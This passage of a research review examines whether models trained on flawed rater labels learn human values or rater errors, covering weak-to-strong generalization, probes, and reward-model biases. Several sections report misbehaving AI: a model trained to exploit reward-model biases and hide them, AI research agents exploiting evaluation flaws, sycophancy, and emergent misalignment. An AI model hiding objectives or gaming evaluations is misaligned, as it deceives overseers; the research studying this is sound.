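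The concept a learner adopts depends on both how natural each concept is and how well it fits the data. In the earlier illustration, the value hypothesis had a 100-bit advantage in naturalness, but the competing hypothesis overtook it after 3,100 comparisons.

### What different rater pools share

Wentworth's later work gives a stricter test for a natural abstraction. A *latent* is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain several things people do observe. It is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

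- *Mediation*: once we know the latent, the parts of the system are approximately independent, so one part says nothing more about another.
- *Redundancy*: we can recover the latent, at least approximately, from any single part.

The energy, volume and particle count of a gas are an example of a natural latent. Chaotic motion soon makes any other measurement of the gas useless for predicting its later state. When a natural latent exists, systems that model the same data in different ways can translate it into each other's terms, which is one reason to expect different minds to share the concept.

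We can apply the two conditions to rater pools. Suppose that several pools judge the same responses, and that each pool's scores count as one part of the system. A response's score in pool *i* is then

s_i = v + e + u_i

Here *v* is the value of the response, *e* is an error that all the pools share, such as overrating a confident tone, and u_i is an error found only in pool *i*, perhaps because its guidelines included an example with a numbered list.

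The error u_1 does not meet the redundancy condition, because it cannot be recovered from the second pool's scores. The raters in that pool never saw the first pool's guidelines. Comparing pools can therefore expose artifacts of a particular workforce or set of instructions, and a concept that is natural across the pools will not include those artifacts.

The shared error *e* remains because every pool's scores contain it, mixed with value *v* in the same way, so each pool provides an estimate of *v* + *e*. Value alone fails mediation because it leaves the pools' scores correlated. Suppose *v*, *e* and each pool's own error *u_i* are all independent, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Among responses of equal value, the scores from two pools still have a correlation of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67, because both pools overrate the same confident answers. Conditioning on *v* + *e* removes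 this correlation. The sum is therefore the better natural latent, and a learner that found it would have learned the bias people share along with what they value.

Ng and colleagues' method has the same limit. The difference between the two kinds of error also partly explains why recruiting raters from more countries might help. A habit absent from even one pool fails the redundancy test in the same way as u_1. But the test would also remove a value that one pool does not share, and some errors may be common to everyone who has three minutes to check an answer.

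### Natural relative to which data

Both conditions depend on what counts as part of the system. If researchers add medical records to the rater pools, they cannot recover the raters' preference for confident answers from the records, because a drug interaction harms patients no matter how confidently someone denied it. This shared error then no longer meets the redundancy condition. Much of what people value doesn't meet it either, since medical records show whether an answer was correct but not how much detail the reader wanted.

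*Abstractions are not Natural* raises a more general objection. It suggests that for any abstraction one system forms, one could build another system that observes the same world with different sensors and never forms it. A system that cannot detect colour will have no concept of blue, and a person born with much duller senses would lack many concepts that seem natural to everyone else. A review of Wentworth's essay similarly describes natural abstractions as a product of both the world and the learner's built-in tendencies, such as looking for patterns that recur and stay close together in space and time.

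Wentworth accepts part of this. People who have never encountered snow probably have no concept of it, but they recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they see it. He thinks the world determines which abstractions a learner could form, and that which of these it has depends on what it has observed.

A reward model learns to judge responses from raters' choices, so it gets no training signal about a mistake that no rater notices. The underlying network may still have the information needed to recognize the mistake, because it was also trained on corrections, medical textbooks and complaints about bad advice. Wentworth's hope depends on this wider knowledge influencing what the network learns from the choices. But people wrote those texts too, and they probably overlooked some of the same things as the raters.

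## Whether models trained on flawed labels learn the value or the rater

Experiments can test part of Wentworth's hope. Researchers train a pretrained model on labels with known errors, then check whether it learns the errors or relies on what it learned in pretraining. They need correct answers to check against, so most experiments use facts, sums or chess, and few involve anything like values.

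### Weak supervisors and strong students

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues ran the first large test (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023). They wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small language model to stand in for the people. They trained this *weak supervisor* on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much larger model, the *strong student*, on the supervisor's labels, including the mistaken ones.

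The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) measures how far the student gets beyond its supervisor:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

All three terms are accuracies, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. In one experiment, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for a newer vision model. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, and its student reached 64.2%. With correct labels, the same student reached 74.9%. The PGR is therefore 7.6/18.3, or about 42%. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers would have a PGR of zero.

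The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Most effective remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as inference and sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confident predictions |
| Chess puzzles | From near zero to over 40% | Training a chain of models of intermediate size |
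| Predicting preferences between ChatGPT responses | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Training on the responses first, without the preferences |

The confidence remedy makes the student more confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The remedy for preferences raised PGR by only 10 to 20 points.

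Students did worst on preferences, the task closest to learning values. But the "correct" labels for that task were the choices of ChatGPT's human raters, so a student that had learned what people value would have been marked wrong wherever the raters were wrong. The 10% therefore shows how little of the raters' judgment students recovered from a small model's imitation of it, not how close they came to human values.

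Burns and colleagues leave open why preferences were so much harder. Perhaps the student models had learned the concept of a positive review in pretraining, but no single concept that matched the ChatGPT raters' choices. Burns and colleagues also do not claim that their approach would recover values. They assume that a concept such as honesty will be natural enough to future systems for developers to elicit it, and that the hard philosophical questions about human values can wait until AI systems help with alignment research.

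### When the errors follow a rule

A student that fits its supervisor's labels perfectly has a PGR of zero, so any gain depends on an imperfect fit. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it finished one pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 5 points for preferences and 15 for the language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels. The rise and fall resembles the window in Wentworth's argument, which closes as labels accumulate.

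Larger students nevertheless copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones. This is encouraging, but the students' pretraining had not prepared them to imitate a small language model. Internet text is full of human mistakes, and Burns and colleagues warn that future models may find human errors much easier to imitate.

The number of errors matters, but so does how easily a student can learn them. Random errors can leave the right answer as the most common label, as in Davis's example of handwritten digits. But if a supervisor mislabels the 30 longest questions in every 100, a student can match every label by learning to answer long questions wrongly.

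Burns and colleagues tested both kinds of error at the same error rate. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. When the longest prompts had the wrong labels, students overfitted much faster than they did to a real supervisor's errors. In a simpler test with science questions, a student that could reproduce its supervisor exactly hardly improved on it, while a student trained on labels with the same number of random errors became much more accurate than those labels.

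Real raters are unlikely to make errors as severe as mislabelling every long prompt, but a preference for length is a similarly simple rule, so they probably fall between the two cases.

Students learned almost nothing beyond their labels when the prompt gave away the supervisor's answer. Burns and colleagues added to each question a remark in which someone calls the proposed answer correct or incorrect, always in line with the supervisor's label. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence remedy, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%. Models could learn sycophancy from preference data in a similar way. If raters favour responses that match the user's stated opinion, the prompt already contains much of what a model needs to predict their choices.

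### Errors that students inherit

A student model that starts at 60% accuracy might reach 75% after training on labels from a supervisor that is only 70% accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) looks for an explanation in the models' complementary knowledge, since each gets some questions right that the other gets wrong. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show in a simple model that a student can take the easy features of a task from its supervisor and rely on its own pretraining for the hard ones. The student benefits from this only where its pretraining contains what the supervisor lacks.

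Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly which errors a student inherits, for students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels. In the main case, the student reproduces whatever part of the labels it can represent and drops the rest. Its average squared error is then

student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

Here A is the error that remains when the student learns from correct labels. Two equally accurate supervisors can leave the same student with very different errors. Suppose A is zero and both supervisors have an average squared error of 5. If the student can represent 4 points of the first supervisor's error but only 1 point of the second's, it inherits an error of 4 from the first and 1 from the second.

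A language model can easily represent length and a confident tone, so this result suggests that it would fully inherit the raters' bias toward them. It also suggests that a more capable student should inherit more errors, because it can represent more of them. Burns and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because the formula describes a student that has learned all it can from unlimited labels, and real training stops long before that.

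Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data cannot always determine which supervisor a student should trust, because different combinations of target and error can produce the same labels, as with value and rater error. A limited number of correct labels can identify the right supervisor. The number needed depends on how many differences between supervisors remain unresolved, not on how complex the student is. Experts can often provide these labels for factual questions, but for values someone must first decide which labels are correct.

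Spurious correlations can also prevent a student from improving on its supervisor. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, give the example of telling cows, usually seen in pastures, from camels, usually seen in deserts. Their theory compares the share of atypical examples, such as a cow in a desert, in the supervisor's training data with the share in the data it labels for the student. If the shares are equal, the student beats its supervisor once it has enough labels. If they differ, the student may not, and the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference.

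In preference data, the atypical pairs might be those in which the better response is shorter. A developer who collected more of these pairs for the student but let the old supervisor label them could lose the gain. This analysis assumes that both models can learn the correct rule and that the supervisor falls short because it has too little data, but more examples would not stop raters from favoring confident answers.

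Other follow-ups confirm that students copy errors. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that students overfit substantially to wrong labels. Filtering out those labels could leave a poorer set of questions, and students trained on what remained generalised badly to hard questions. Improving both the labels and the questions raised the PGR on maths problems, to 100% for some models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes, from theory and experiments, that students should not train too long on a weak supervisor's labels. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines reward models whose training and test preferences differ, and its title suggests that gains may not carry over.

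AI agents have since raised the PGR on a chat dataset close to its maximum. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days on methods from earlier work and reached 23%, with small Qwen models as supervisor and student. Claude-based agents then reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agents also exploited flaws in the evaluation in unexpected ways, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

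The agents had access to an evaluation server, so they could keep trying methods until one scored well. This kind of search needs right answers to score against, so nobody could run it on a question where people disagree about the answer. It can also settle on a method that suits only one dataset.

### Reading the correct answer from a model's internals

A model that outputs a labeller's errors may still represent the right answer internally. Burns and colleagues found a hint of this using a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads answers from a model's internal activity. A probe trained on correct labels was right 72% of the time on the original models. After the models had trained on a weak supervisor's flawed labels, a new probe was right 78% of the time, so that training had made the correct answer easier to find.

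*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) studies this directly, using models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In the inference task, he calls a hypothesis a contradiction whenever it contains a word such as "not", an artifact that Gururangan and colleagues had found. Training eight language models on each of 12 datasets produced 96 "quirky" models.

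Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. In the middle layers of the networks, the probes mostly picked up the correct answer. They would have picked up Bob's errors if the models had represented only the answer they were about to give. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, measured by how well it ranked true statements above false ones. It still recovered 75% when it was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. For the inference task, that figure was 86%, so the models could follow the negation shortcut and still represent whether the hypothesis contradicted the premise.

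Some probes in the later layers followed the model's output, including its errors, so researchers have to choose the layer carefully. The results also depended on wording. For one model, average recovery across methods fell from 63% to 41% when the prompts varied in style.

The correct answer is harder to find in a model that has learned rater artifacts than in a quirky model. Quirky models are trained on correct labels whenever Alice's name appears, so representing the correct answer is useful during training, and the name indicates when to give it. Preference data have no such marker for the comparisons that raters judged well. If raters nearly always favour confident answers, training does not teach the model to distinguish accuracy from confidence, although it may already represent them separately because of pretraining.

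The probes also had to be trained on Alice's labels. Probes trained on Bob's labels did not simply switch to the correct answers when Alice's name appeared, which suggests that the models represented his rule in both contexts. A supervised probe can therefore find either the truth or the labeller's rule, depending on the labels used to train it.

Some probes avoid labels almost entirely by looking for a signal that reverses when a statement is negated. In the hardest test, these probes recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% or 36%, depending on the method, when trained on everything. The approach also assumes that each statement is either true or false, which holds for "these two medicines are safe together" but is less clear for "this reply is comforting enough".

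### A model taught about reward-model biases

A model might also form a concept of whatever scores its answers, and produce what it expects to score well. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a model from a 2025 auditing game, in which researchers tried to discover the model's hidden objectives. Marks and colleagues had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models. One was that reward models score recipes higher for including chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate. Another was that they penalise nullable types in Kotlin code. Further training taught the model to hide these biases.

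The model reportedly also exploited biases that its training had never rewarded. A general tendency to do whatever reward models are supposed to like would explain this better than a collection of separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. *Diff Mining* identifies the words whose predicted probability changes most in fine-tuning. Its top results for this model included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", but also several forms of "AI", which reflect the theme that all 52 biases share.

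The errors in this experiment were systematic by design, and chocolate is clearly wrong for most recipes. But the researchers themselves gave the model its beliefs about reward models. The result shows what a model can do with such beliefs, but not that it would form them from preference comparisons. Real models may still acquire them from pretraining text, which can include published audits of reward models, including those described earlier.

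This result carries over to values more easily than the others. A model can predict that raters will like a comforting reply without a right answer about how much comfort to offer. People who disagree about what is good may still have habits that a model can learn.

### Concepts that models have before fine-tuning

If a model already has a concept of the target from pretraining, it should be able to learn a task without outside labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests this by having models generate their own labels, searching for a set that is mutually coherent, and fine-tuning the models on it. This method matched training on the best available labels and beat training on crowdworkers' labels at checking maths solutions, judging truthfulness and predicting preferences. The researchers also used it to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet.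 On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to moral judgments. The resulting reward model was 71–75% accurate, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels.

These results are good evidence that models have useful concepts before any labeling, but it is less clear what those concepts are. A maths solution is correct or not whatever people think of it, but the "correct" labels for preferences and moral judgments are themselves people's judgments. A model could match those labels using a concept of what people usually call good, which Wentworth distinguishes from what they value. Coherence doesn't show which concept a model has, because a consistent preference for longer answers is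 also coherent.

*Emergent misalignment*, in which narrow fine-tuning changes a model's conduct far outside the task, is evidence of a broader concept. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may also give harmful advice on subjects unrelated to code. One explanation is that models learn a general concept of good and bad conduct during pretraining, and the narrow training shifts them toward bad conduct in general.

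*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports several signs that emergent misalignment depends on what models learned earlier. The misalignment was broad but uneven, and a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also changed internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated questions. When the researchers varied the learning schedule, they found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere.

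The bad examples in this kind of experiment are systematic, and experts can confirm that some, such as insecure code, are bad. But the concept behind the shift could be a type of character that appears in many texts, such as a malicious or careless assistant, rather than human values. The unevenness is also evidence against a single concept governing all of a model's behavior.

If a model had a broad concept of good conduct, a few labels could shape much of its behaviour, as Wentworth hoped, but bad labels would also affect more of its behaviour. If raters reward flattery, and the model's concept of a flatterer includes dishonesty, training on their choices might make it less honest about other things. A preference for length seems less likely to affect other behaviour in this way, because padding an answer is hardly a sign of bad character. Experiments with deliberately harmful examples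 cannot show whether ordinary rater artifacts have such effects.

### Values that differ between base models

Reward models also keep some leanings of the language models they are built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each one score possible one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, but ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked about the worst thing ever.

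In an earlier study, some of the same researchers examined two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one based on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the original language models, whose word probabilities showed the same pattern before any reward-model training. They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical comparisons. With the roughly 77,000 comparisons in the Skywork collection, the difference shrank for about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. In tests with another dataset, counteracting the difference took about 100,000 comparisons or more.

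Even after that many comparisons, both families still differed from reward models based on Qwen, a third family. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly from each other after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

These results fit Wentworth's later distinction between the inputs to human values and the values themselves. Both families clearly represent love and freedom, so these may well be natural abstractions, but the families rank them differently. If the ranking were also a natural abstraction, one would expect more capable models to converge on it. But when Christian and colleagues compared the word probabilities of Llama and Gemma models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the gap between "Love" and "Freedom" generally grew with size.

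One-word answers are a narrow test, although Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer responses. Preference datasets probably contain few comparisons about what the greatest thing ever is, so the scores may reflect the base model mainly because raters' choices barely constrain them. The base model may matter less for ordinary requests. Most of the labels in the Skywork collection came from other models, so the narrower gap there is not clear evidence of human influence.

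Unlike the other experiments, this one has no labels that can be called errors. Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer, so accuracy and PGR can't show which reward model is closer to what people value. More comparisons can bring the two models closer together, but they do so by moving both toward the labellers' choices.
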